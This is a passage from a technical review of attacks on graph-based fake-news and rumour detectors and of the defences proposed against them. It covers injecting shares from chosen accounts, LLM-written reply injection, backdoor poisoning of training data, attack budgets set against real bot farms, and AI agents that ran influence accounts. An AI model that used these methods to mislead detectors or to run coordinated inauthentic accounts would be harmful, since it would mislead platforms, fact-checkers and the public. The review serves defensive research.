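|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100 or more | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the simplified example, ten accounts can outweigh at most 13 genuine sharers. But the detectors may also have made fewer mistakes on popular stories to begin with, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues left sharer trees out of their experiments because they considered attacks on them infeasible. They argue that an attacker would need many accounts to share the same story, and that simple outlier checks would easily catch this.

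### Attacks on sharer trees

Zhu and colleagues tested the same idea on trees a year later. Their attacker does not know how the detector builds its graph, so the attack adds records of shares to the raw data that every detector starts from. Each controlled account adds one post. For each story, the attacker can use as many accounts as originally shared it, so the attack can double the cascade.

In the example, this would lower the average suspicion from 0.8 to 0.45. An average story in the UPFD graphs has about 130 sharers on Politifact and 57 on Gossipcop, so the attacker needs about that many accounts.

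The attacker also trains stand-in detectors on the same kind of data. This requires labelled cascades and the sharers' past posts, but no access to the real detector. The table gives the percentage of stories that each detector got wrong before and after the attack.

| Detector | Politifact, fake stories | Politifact, true stories | Gossipcop, fake stories | Gossipcop, true stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
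| UPFD with GCN | 0.26 → 0.98 | 0.10 → 0.72 | 0.02 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.84 |
| UPFD with GraphSAGE | 0.26 → 0.96 | 0.13 → 0.86 | 0.02 → 0.68 | 0.05 → 0.68 |
| UPFD with GAT | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.14 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.64 |
| Bi-GCN | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.10 → 0.92 | 0.04 → 0.63 | 0.05 → 0.78 |

If an attacker did this to every Politifact story, Bi-GCN would be right less than 10% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Few of these errors existed before the attack. Even if Bi-GCN still got wrong every fake story it had misclassified before, the attack changed its verdict on about 89% of the fake stories it had got right.

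UPFD failed too, although it also passes the article's text straight to the classifier, where added shares can't change it. The GAT version was the most resistant on Politifact, but on Gossipcop it misclassified 75% of fake stories, more than the GraphSAGE version.

Most of the effect came from choosing which accounts shared the stories. When Zhu and colleagues added the same number of shares from random accounts, UPFD with GCN misclassified 29% of Politifact's fake stories, up from 26%, and Bi-GCN misclassified 22%, up from 21%. A surge of ordinary bot traffic would therefore probably have little effect on these detectors. In the example, adding accounts that average 0.8 would leave the story's score at 0.8, however many joined.

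An attack designed for one kind of graph was also much less effective on another. When Zhu and colleagues ran the 2023 attack with their own larger budget, the error rate on fake Politifact stories reached 0.97 for a GCN on the user-news graph, but only 0.39 for UPFD with GCN. Their own attack worked on all four kinds of graph, including the news-to-news graph of a detector called DECOR, though it worked less well against DECOR on true stories.

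An attacker could also add shares to get an accurate report labelled fake, and its publisher could do nothing to prevent it. Even if the detector only decided which stories fact-checkers review first, the attack would direct them to the wrong ones.

The argument against attacking trees is that it takes many accounts and that simple checks would catch it. It does take many accounts, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number is only 57 to 130 for an average story in these data. Nobody tested whether simple checks would catch the attack. Zhu and colleagues list a less perceptible attack as future work, which suggests that they did not consider this one well hidden.

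### Content counts for more than shape

Added posts bring new content to a tree and change its shape. Zhu and colleagues tested these effects separately on detectors that use the words of posts. In one version the added posts had no text, in another they had text taken at random from existing posts, and in a third they had text chosen as part of the attack. The table gives the resulting error rates.

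| Detector and data | Before the attack | Empty posts | Random text | Chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN, Politifact | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Bi-GCN, Gossipcop | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| UPFD with GCN, Politifact | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| UPFD with GAT, Politifact | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Adding empty posts barely mattered on Politifact, even though they could double the size of the tree. This is consistent with evidence that the links add little to these detectors' accuracy. If a detector relies on what people wrote or what they had posted before, an attacker needs to imitate those posts.

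Position still matters for some models, because the links determine how the new content spreads through the tree. The error rate of UPFD with GCN on Politifact ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 depending on where the added posts attached. The range was 0.48 to 0.50 for GAT and 0.81 to 0.90 for GraphSAGE.

An attacker on a real platform would have less control over position than in this experiment, because the detector uses rules to infer each sharer's parent. But accounts that shared the story directly still raised the error rate of UPFD with GCN to 0.79, so losing that control would not stop the attack.

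### Replies written by language models

Replies give an attacker more freedom, because a reply can contain any text and the platform records which post it answers. Language models have made replies easy to write. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) developed an attack of this kind in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*. They criticise earlier attacks for unrealistically assuming, for example, that the attacker can change user data or see inside the detector.

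In *SINCon*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran this attack with at most 50 added replies per rumour, written by GPT-3.5, by then an old model. Bi-GCN's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 76.0% on Twitter data and from 91.4% to 64.6% on Weibo data. The accuracy of GACL, the detector with BERT features, fell from 87.5% to 53.5% on Twitter and from 92.0% to 49.3% on Weibo.

The attack targets only rumours, which make up about half of each collection. The lowest scores stay near 50%, which suggests that the scores cover the whole test set. If they do, accuracy on rumours alone fell about twice as far as the reported scores, and Bi-GCN would have missed more than half of the Weibo rumours it had previously detected.

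The attacker did not need to know the exact model. Replies prepared against a different detector, GARD, cut Bi-GCN's accuracy on Weibo to 56.5%, a larger drop than replies prepared against Bi-GCN itself caused.

The budget is much smaller than the one in the sharer-tree experiments. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1,111 posts per tree on Twitter and 816 on Weibo, so 50 replies are about 5% and 6% of an average tree. The averaging example can't explain an effect this large, because adding 50 accounts at 0.1 to 1,111 at the original average would change the verdict only if that average was already within 0.02 of the threshold.

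This may be partly because a few huge cascades pull up the average size. The smallest trees in both collections have only ten posts. The detector's trees may also leave out bare retweets, as the Twitter15 trees probably do, so the 50 replies could be a much larger part of its input. Another reason is that a few unusual posts can change a network's internal values a lot, while a suspicion score can't go below 0.

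Detectors that read a story's comments as plain text, without a tree, have the same weakness. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) added AI-written comments to mislead a 2019 detector by Shu and colleagues, which reads both the story and its comments. The detector's F1 score on Weibo typically fell by more than 18%. The comments came from small open language models with at most 32 billion parameters.

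### Attacks on the training data

All these attacks leave the detector's training unchanged. An attacker who can also change the training data could build in a hidden weakness, known as a backdoor. The detector would then give the attacker's chosen label to stories that carry a certain pattern of added replies, and work normally on all others.

In *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added replies to 5% of the training stories outside the class they wanted the detector to predict, and changed those stories' labels. At test time they added replies equal to 20% of the posts in each story's tree. Bi-GCN gave the attacker's label to 99.3 to 100% of the altered test stories on Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. The rates for GAT were lower on Twitter15 (86.1%) and Twitter16 (68.3%), which Jin and colleagues attribute to the small attention weights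 it gives to added replies.

The backdoor is hard to notice because the detector still works on ordinary stories. Bi-GCN's accuracy on them fell by at most 0.8 points, and on Twitter15 it rose slightly.

When the added replies had random content, the attack's success rate against a GCN was under 2% on all three collections. This is some evidence that content matters more than shape, but it is weaker than the evidence from the experiment with empty posts, because the attack trains the detector to respond to particular content.

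A backdoor also needs much more access than the other attacks. An outsider would have to get false labels past the journalists and fact-checkers who label most benchmarks. A detector trained on reports from ordinary users would be more vulnerable, because the same accounts could supply both the replies and the labels.

### What real networks could do

The success rates above come from simulations on recorded cascades. In these simulations, the attacker had the necessary accounts, the platform did not react, and the detector never changed. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluation that takes the attacker's budget into account instead of reporting accuracy alone. A first step would be to compare the budgets in the experiments with the sizes of account networks that people have found.

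Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, searched 49,331 Twitter cascades from the 2019 UK general election for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. Such similarity does not by itself prove that the accounts were fake. No cascade contained more than 236 of these accounts.

Other networks were larger. The US Justice Department (2024) announced the search of 968 accounts that Russian actors had used for an AI-enhanced bot farm. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that X said in August 2026 it had found a farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which posted in ways that could manipulate debate about American AI and energy policy.

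A month later, The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation that traced thousands of AI-run accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 working accounts. It says this was defensive research and denies running influence campaigns.

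The last column of the table uses the $0.75n$ rule to estimate the largest number of genuine sharers that each group could outweigh.

| Group of accounts | Accounts | Genuine sharers outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| X accounts posting on AI and energy, 2026 | 200 | 266 |
| Largest group in one UK election cascade, 2019 | 236 | 314 |
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | 968 | 1,290 |
| IntelEye's working accounts, 2026 | about 1,000 | about 1,300 |
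| X's whole bot farm, 2026 | 200,000 | about 267,000 |

Any of these groups could in principle outweigh the sharers of an average story in Politifact or Gossipcop, but only the largest could outweigh those of a story as popular as the one about the buses. These estimates favor the attacker because they assume that every account shares the same story and looks trustworthy to the detector. Dozens of accounts sharing one article at about the same time would be easy to spot, and most bot accounts probably don't have histories that a detector associates with true news.

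Accounts with credible histories used to be expensive. Wang and colleagues assume that paid workers with established accounts cost more than bots but have much more influence. AI may be narrowing the difference between the two. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agents in the 2026 campaigns opened accounts and filled them with posts on their own. UPFD represents each sharer by 200 past posts, and a language model can write that many in minutes.

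An attacker needs even fewer accounts to alter a reply tree, because its nodes are posts and one account can write many. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) studies a social network for AI agents where four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments. The evidence suggests that one person ran all four. Such activity would be much easier to notice on a network with human users, but it shows that counting an attacker's accounts can understate how many nodes they can add to the trees Bi-GCN classifies.

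Real campaigns already use AI-written comments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments claiming data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI banned the accounts.

#### Limited influence on people

Many fake accounts have little effect on human readers. Di Marco and colleagues found that the coordinated accounts in the UK cascades had limited influence, measured by how many users shared the post directly from them. IntelEye's co-founder said the comments its accounts left to boost engagement were not very successful. OpenAI found that campaigns relying on fake social media accounts appeared to reach fewer people than those that placed false stories in established news outlets, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians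 using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Di Marco and colleagues also studied 19 networks from verified state-backed operations. They simulated how far a message would spread from each campaign's accounts and from the same number of well-placed accounts. Several campaigns spread the message at least as far as the well-placed accounts did.

A share adds a node to the cascade even if nobody reads it, and the detector's average gives that node the same weight as any other. A campaign could therefore change a verdict without persuading any readers.

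#### Removing the accounts

The attack experiments don't account for platforms removing fake accounts. X, for example, took down a bot farm it found, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026). If a platform deletes the added accounts, it can rebuild the sharing tree without them and correct the verdict.

Finding the accounts may be getting harder. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates discussions on the messaging service Telegram, reports that researchers have documented real botnets run by language models. It also cites a test in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet of this kind. Researchers now look for coordination between accounts as well as signs that a single account is automated, but botnets that use language models can easily avoid surface signs such as identical wording.

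There is also little evidence that anyone has tried to fool a cascade-based detector, and the networks above are not known to have targeted one. Their operators were trying to reach readers, and might behave differently if a detector's verdict determined how many readers a story got.

Cascades in Monti and colleagues' data were nearly complete within hours, so fake accounts that lasted a day could keep a false story unlabelled through most of its spread, even if the platform later removed them all.

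## Defences and how they were tested

A platform needs a detector that withstands accounts added by an attacker, or a way to catch those accounts before the verdict. Researchers have proposed changing how a detector is trained and how it weighs links and posts, as well as adding checks outside the model. Most tested their proposals on ordinary data, which is much easier to handle than an opponent trying to change the verdict.

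### Random changes and chosen changes

The tests disturb the tree in different ways. Random deletion removes posts or links regardless of their content. Noisy comments are real replies that say little about the claim, such as jokes and quarrels. An adaptive opponent knows or guesses how the detector works and adds the posts most likely to change its verdict.

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of altered versions of a tree that an opponent could afford to produce, and $L(G')$ the detector's loss on one of them. A test with random changes estimates the average on the left, while an opponent looks for the maximum on the right:

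$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{G' \in \mathcal{T}} L(G') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{G' \in \mathcal{T}} L(G')$$

The average effect of adding accounts can be tiny even when the maximum effect is large. The false story in the averaging example has 20 sharers who average 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose 1,000 other accounts are available, 16 scoring 0.1 and the rest 0.8. Adding 16 accounts changes the verdict only if they are exactly the 16 low scorers. A random draw would pick them less than once in $10^{34}$ tries, but an opponent who can estimate the scores would pick them at once.

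Resisting shares from random accounts is no evidence that a defence would stop an attacker, because detectors without any defence can resist them too. Zhu and colleagues found that shares from random accounts barely affected UPFD with GCN or Bi-GCN, while shares from chosen accounts misled both on most fake stories.

Noisy comments are a poor substitute too. Nobody wrote them to mislead the detector, and similar comments appear in its training data.

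### Training on altered trees

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same tree, and different vectors to copies of different trees. The network should then rely less on any detail that an alteration can remove. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the vectors of the two copies and $z_k$ are the vectors of other trees, a common form of the loss is

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{z_1 \cdot z_2/\tau}}{e^{z_1 \cdot z_2/\tau} + \sum_k e^{z_1 \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

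The products measure similarity, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With $\tau = 0.5$ and two other trees at similarities of 0.1 and 0.3, the loss is 0.41 if the copies have a similarity of 0.9 and 0.98 if they have a similarity of 0.3. The formula contains no label, so a model can learn from trees that nobody has fact-checked.

RDEA, a 2021 detector by He and colleagues, brought this method to propagation trees with three kinds of alteration. Feng et al. (2023), in *BiMGCL*, objected that it reads the tree in only one direction. Their own model alters both the top-down and the bottom-up graph:

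- **Masking** replaces the features of randomly chosen replies with random noise, but leaves the source post alone.
- **Subsampling** starts a random walk at the source and keeps the part of the tree that the walk reaches.
- **Edge modification** changes some of the links.

BiMGCL compares individual posts as well as whole trees before it trains on labels. GACL, from 2022, combines contrastive and adversarial learning to resist noise in the content of posts. RAGCL, by Cui and Jia, keeps the source post and the deeper discussions when it deletes posts.

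*RumorGuard* reruns several of these models on the same random five-way splits. The table gives accuracy on unaltered trees. It also covers EBGCN and RumorGuard itself, two defences that work differently. The datasets include Weibo21, a Chinese collection of 5,266 stories from nine subject areas.

| Model | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo | Weibo21 | Politifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 83.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
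| RDEA | 87.5% | 87.4% | 93.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| GACL | 86.9% | 86.1% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| RAGCL | 87.8% | 86.9% | 94.4% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| EBGCN | 80.5% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| RumorGuard | 88.3% | 88.2% | 95.6% | 87.1% | 92.0% |

The three contrastive models, RDEA, GACL and RAGCL, score up to about 6 points higher than Bi-GCN, so the extra training does not reduce ordinary accuracy. But random splits of the data let a detector recognise events, and a network that learns to match two copies of a tree can do so from the event keywords they share.

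When Zhang and colleagues tested GACL against message injection, it lost more accuracy than Bi-GCN on both collections, although Bi-GCN has no protection against noisy content. Part of the reason may be that GACL encodes replies with BERT, which could give fluent invented replies more influence than word counts would. GACL scored better than Bi-GCN on ordinary data, but that advantage did not hold under attack.

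### Doubting the links

The detector EBGCN (Edge-enhanced Bayesian Graph Convolutional Network) treats each link in a tree as possibly wrong. *Towards Propagation Uncertainty*, which introduced it, gives two reasons: rumour producers can create fake supporting posts or remove opposing ones, and the recorded tree is often incomplete. EBGCN starts from Bi-GCN's two directed graphs and recomputes the weight of each link at every layer:

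$$A^{(l)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma(W_t\, g_t + b_t) \cdot A^{(l-1)}, \qquad g_t = f_t\big(\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert\big)$$

- $\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$ is the distance between the current values of the two linked posts.
- $f_t$, $W_t$ and $b_t$ are trained, one set for each of $T$ assumed types of relation. The best $T$ was between 2 and 4.
- $\sigma$ is here the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

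If there is one type of relation and the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1 minus twice the distance after training, a link between posts at a distance of 0.5 keeps half its weight, and a link at a distance of 2 keeps about 5%. A second loss term reduces the difference between two estimates of the relation types, one from the posts' values and one from the model's learned distribution over those types.

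The paper reports that EBGCN scored 89.2% on Twitter15 and 91.5% on Twitter16, 2 to 3 points above its rerun of Bi-GCN. On PHEME, where the models were tested on one event at a time after training on the others, EBGCN scored 69.0% and Bi-GCN 49.2%. However, the team chose its settings using one of the test folds in each data set, which favours the model they were tuning. In the later rerun in the table above, EBGCN scored below Bi-GCN on four of five data sets.

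The paper's experiments cover ordinary test trees and cascades cut short, plus one PHEME example in which the model reduced the weight of an irrelevant reply. None of them altered a tree on purpose, so this is at most evidence about naturally noisy comments.

An opponent could also exploit the way EBGCN averages all posts equally at the end, because a post whose links have almost no weight still contributes its own values. In the averaging example, cutting every link to the 16 added accounts would leave the average at 0.49 and the verdict unchanged. The link weights also depend on how similar two posts are, and an opponent can write replies that resemble the source.

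#### Correcting for popularity

*DECOR* (Wu and Hooi, 2023) addresses a different error. Its detector uses a graph of news stories, in which the link between two stories is stronger when more users have shared both. Popular stories have many sharers in common whether they are true or false, so a widely shared fake story can have strong links to real ones.

DECOR corrects for this with a statistical model of networks, the degree-corrected stochastic blockmodel. Let $d_i$ be the total weight of story $i$'s links, $m$ the number of links in the graph and $C$ the number of users who shared both stories. The model treats $C$ as a random count that averages $d_i d_j\,p/m^2$ if the stories have the same label and $d_i d_j\,q/m^2$ if they do not, with $p > q$. The evidence that the labels match is then

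$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{same label})}{P(C \mid \text{different labels})} = e^{-\frac{d_i d_j}{m^2}(p-q)} \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{C}$$

Suppose the model predicts that two popular stories will have 20 sharers in common if their labels match and 10 if they differ. If they have 12, the likelihood ratio of matching to differing labels is $e^{-10} \times 2^{12}$, or about 0.19, which suggests different labels. For two obscure stories with predicted counts of 2 and 1, four common sharers give a ratio of about 5.9, which suggests matching labels. The link between the obscure stories is therefore more trustworthy, even though they have fewer sharers in common.

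Real data do not follow the formula exactly, so DECOR replaces it with a small neural network that takes $C$, $d_i$ and $d_j$ and returns a weight between 0 and 1 for the link. DECOR trains this network together with the GNN. Wu and Hooi tested on the newest 20% of stories. Adding the correction to a GCN raised accuracy from 89.7% to 94.8% on Politifact, a difference of about five in 100 test stories, and from 91.5% to 93.1% on Gossipcop. The correction also helped when they trained on only 20% of the data.

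Some of that gain may come from popularity itself. Fake stories drew more engagement than real ones on Politifact and less on Gossipcop. A version of DECOR that used only $d_i$ and $d_j$ often beat the uncorrected GNN.

Zhu and colleagues tested DECOR against the attack that can double a story's number of sharers. Wu and Hooi did not test it against an attacker. The table shows the proportion of stories that DECOR got wrong.

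| Stories | Before | Random added shares | Chosen added shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact, fake | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Politifact, true | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Gossipcop, fake | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Gossipcop, true | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

One detector's accuracy on Politifact's fake stories fell from 82% to 8% after the attack. Accuracy on true stories held up better, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the correction from that of the news-to-news graph.

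The formula suggests that the correction fails because it uses only counts, all of which new shares can change. Suppose 20 accounts that shared the real story also share the popular fake one, doubling the fake story's $d_i$. The expected counts rise to 40 and 20, and the actual count rises from 12 to 32. The ratio is now $e^{-20} \times 2^{32}$, or about 8.9, so the formula now treats the link as reliable instead of unreliable. DECOR's neural network does not have to follow the formula, but it receives the same counts.

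### Keeping only the informative posts

RumorGuard tries to find the part of a tree that justifies the tree's label, called the rationale. The rationale should be sufficient, meaning that it predicts the label as well as the whole tree does, and independent, meaning that the remaining posts add no information about the label once the rationale is known.

A small GNN gives every post a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it belongs to the rationale. RumorGuard then samples three smaller trees:

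1. Two rationale views, drawn mostly from posts with high scores.
2. One complement view, drawn mostly from posts with low scores.

The sufficiency loss pulls the two rationale views together and pushes them away from the rationales of other trees. The independence loss uses the contrastive formula above with complement views as the $z_k$. RumorGuard adds both to the ordinary classification loss. The classifier receives the whole tree, with each post's values multiplied by its score. Unlike EBGCN, this design could give an added post almost no influence on the verdict.

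Its accuracy was the highest in the table on all five data sets, 0.5 to 2.6 points above the next best. Removing the sufficiency loss lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points on four data sets, and removing the independence loss lowered it by less than 1. On Politifact, removing either loss lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 82.2%, well below Bi-GCN. Politifact has only 314 stories, so the drop may reflect unstable training more than the value of the two losses.

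Only the classification loss uses the true-or-false label. The two contrastive losses reward the generator for choosing posts that distinguish a tree from other trees, and an event's keywords do that very well. The classification loss can also reward event keywords when the data is split at random.

*RumorGuard* tests robustness with noisy comments that accumulate over time. On Twitter16, RDEA and RAGCL lost a little accuracy after 12 hours, which the paper attributes to irrelevant later replies, while RumorGuard stayed stable. The paper does not test against an opponent. In one false rumour from Weibo21, the three replies with the highest scores exposed the falsehood. An opponent could exploit a detector that depends on such replies by using fake accounts to post convincing "corrections" under a true story.

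### Training on attacks

Adversarial training shows a detector difficult inputs during training, in the hope that it will handle similar ones later. The cheapest version never writes a post. It moves the vector that represents a tree a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts for Low-Resource Domains via Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2022) computes the shift as

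$$\text{noise} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the tree's vector and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. For a gradient of (3, 4) and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the noise is (0.3, 0.4). The shifted vector then serves as an altered copy for contrastive learning. *A Unified Contrastive Transfer Framework with Propagation Structure* (2023) compares this with randomly dropping features and masking links.

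*HAT4RD* (2021) applies such shifts to the vectors of single posts and of whole events. Its F1 scores were 1.1 to 1.5 points above those of the best earlier model on three data sets, a slight improvement in ordinary performance. But small vector shifts only simulate attacks. They may not match any reply that a person could write, and an opponent who doubles the size of a tree can move the vector much further.

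#### Retraining on added shares

Zeng, Peng and Li (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, came closer to real attacks. They built an attack called SI2AF, in which three groups of accounts share the targeted story and related ones. They added these shares to the user-news graph, retrained five detectors on it and attacked them again. For four of the five detectors, the table gives what appears to be the average probability of "fake" that each assigned to Gossipcop's fake stories.

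| Detector | No attack | Attack by Zhu and colleagues | Attack by Wang and colleagues | SI2AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.4% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 60.5% |
| GAT | 93.1% | 72.9% | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 91.8% | 65.3% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Bi-GCN | 83.9% | 65.1% | 61.4% | 53.7% |

Retraining reduced the drop in probability by 41.5% on average, so more than half of the attack's effect remained. Bi-GCN's average probability of 53.7% was so close to the threshold that the detector probably still missed many fake stories. The detectors did worst against SI2AF, even though it was the attack whose shares they had trained on.

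Even these results may be optimistic. The retraining loss, as Zeng and colleagues write it, covers all stories, apparently including the targeted ones and their labels. They also stop after retraining the detector, whereas an adaptive opponent would train a new attack against it.

Test results depend heavily on the choice of attack. Against an ordinary GraphSAGE detector on Politifact, the 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded on 24% of fake stories with at least 100 sharers, and SI2AF succeeded on 35%. A defence that looked adequate in 2023 could therefore look much weaker two years later, even if the detector had not changed.

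### Unequal weights for neighbours

A graph attention network (GAT) can give a suspicious neighbour less weight, with little loss of accuracy. In experiments by Wang and colleagues without an attack, GAT was 0.7 points less accurate than a GCN on Politifact and 1.5 points more accurate on Gossipcop. Their main attack was indirect, with controlled accounts that shared only other stories, and it was far less successful against GAT than against the GCN.

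When accounts with good records shared the target story directly, the success rate against GAT on stories with few sharers was 82% higher than with the indirect method on Politifact and 148% higher on Gossipcop. The direct method did worse than the indirect one against the GCN and GraphSAGE. An attacker who knows which detector a platform uses can choose the more effective method, so a defence's score against one method is weak evidence of how it would perform against the other.

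Wei and colleagues mention work on whether graph detectors can be provably robust to poisoned training data and backdoors. Such a proof would guarantee that no attack within a stated budget changes a verdict, so defenders would not need to anticipate particular attacks of that size. The guarantee would not cover larger attacks.

### What the cascade cannot reveal

No model that uses only the cascade can always tell true stories from false ones if people can add accounts to manipulate the result. Suppose a false story has 20 genuine sharers whose histories look suspicious, and an opponent adds 20 accounts that look trustworthy. Suppose also that a true story has 20 genuine sharers who look trustworthy, and someone who wants to discredit it adds 20 accounts that look suspicious. If the accounts and links match, the two cascades are identical, so the model must give both stories the same label,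 and one of those labels will be wrong.

The argument assumes that the attacker can imitate genuine accounts perfectly and match them in number. Zhu and colleagues allowed their attacker that many accounts. To tell the two stories apart, a platform needs information from outside the cascade, either about who controls the accounts or about whether the claim is true.

#### Finding the accounts

Platforms can look for automated accounts and remove them before the fake news detector runs. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes bot detection models with more than 98% accuracy on traditional bot behaviour, but bots that use language models are harder to tell from people. Wei and colleagues add that some experimental bots learn to time their interactions to evade detection.

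These account checks have had the clearest test against an adaptive opponent. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) attacks bot detectors built on language models and reduces their accuracy by up to 48%. Its defence, LSABRE, combines several language models and stays 86% accurate under strong adaptive attacks.

If that figure applied equally to bots and people, the filter in the averaging example would keep 14% of the added accounts and 86% of the genuine ones. An attacker would then need about 93 accounts instead of 16 to change the verdict on a story with 20 sharers. But the filter would also discard 14% of real people, which would remove about 2,240 of the 16,000 shares of the post about buses in Austin.

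Checks for coordination test whether groups of accounts share the same stories, or post at the same moments, more often than chance would explain. Popularity creates accidental overlap between accounts, as it does between stories, so these checks need a correction like DECOR's. They also need enough shared activity to compare. Most of the bots in the experiments of Wang and colleagues could add only one share each, which leaves almost no pattern to detect. Genuine fans and campaigners also coordinate, so a platform that removed all coordinated accounts would silence real people.

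Wang and colleagues also recommend that platforms watch what a story's sharers do elsewhere, since the indirect attack never touches the story. They advise giving accounts with good records as much attention as obvious bots, and running several different detectors. They did not test these proposals. A simple way to monitor sharers would be to compute each account's history only up to the moment before the story appeared. This would exclude shares added afterwards to make an account look better, but not a history an opponent had prepared months earlier.

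#### Checking the claim

Some detectors add evidence from outside the platform. Gong and colleagues describe LOSIRD, which retrieves evidence about a claim and links it to the source post in the graph, and DDGCN, which combines snapshots of the tree with a knowledge graph of facts about the people and things mentioned. HAT4RD beat LOSIRD on ordinary benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure the main advantage of outside evidence, which is that an attacker can't change an encyclopedia entry by adding shares.

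If the model averages evidence in as just a few more nodes, 50 added replies can outweigh it. A separate check that gives a confident result and supplies half of the final score can withstand any number of added accounts, as highly suspicious wording did in the averaging example. UPFD already combines the article's text with its cascade and still failed under attack, so a second input is not enough unless it has substantial weight in the final score.

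Evidence checks also can't settle new claims when there is nothing to retrieve yet. Filters for machine-written replies have a gap too, because Wei and colleagues report that attackers can mislead a detector by inserting real user comments they have selected.

#### Human review

Experts can check a claim without relying on its cascade, but their work is expensive. If they use the detector to decide which stories to check first, an opponent can push false ones down the queue.

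Reviewing some stories at random, whatever their score, would limit this. If reviewers checked a random 5% of all stories, a campaign that kept 50 false ones out of the queue would have a 92% chance of having at least one checked. Reviewers could then look for the accounts that shared it on other stories. However, the random check would miss most individual false stories, and the review could easily take longer than the few hours in which a cascade does most of its spreading.
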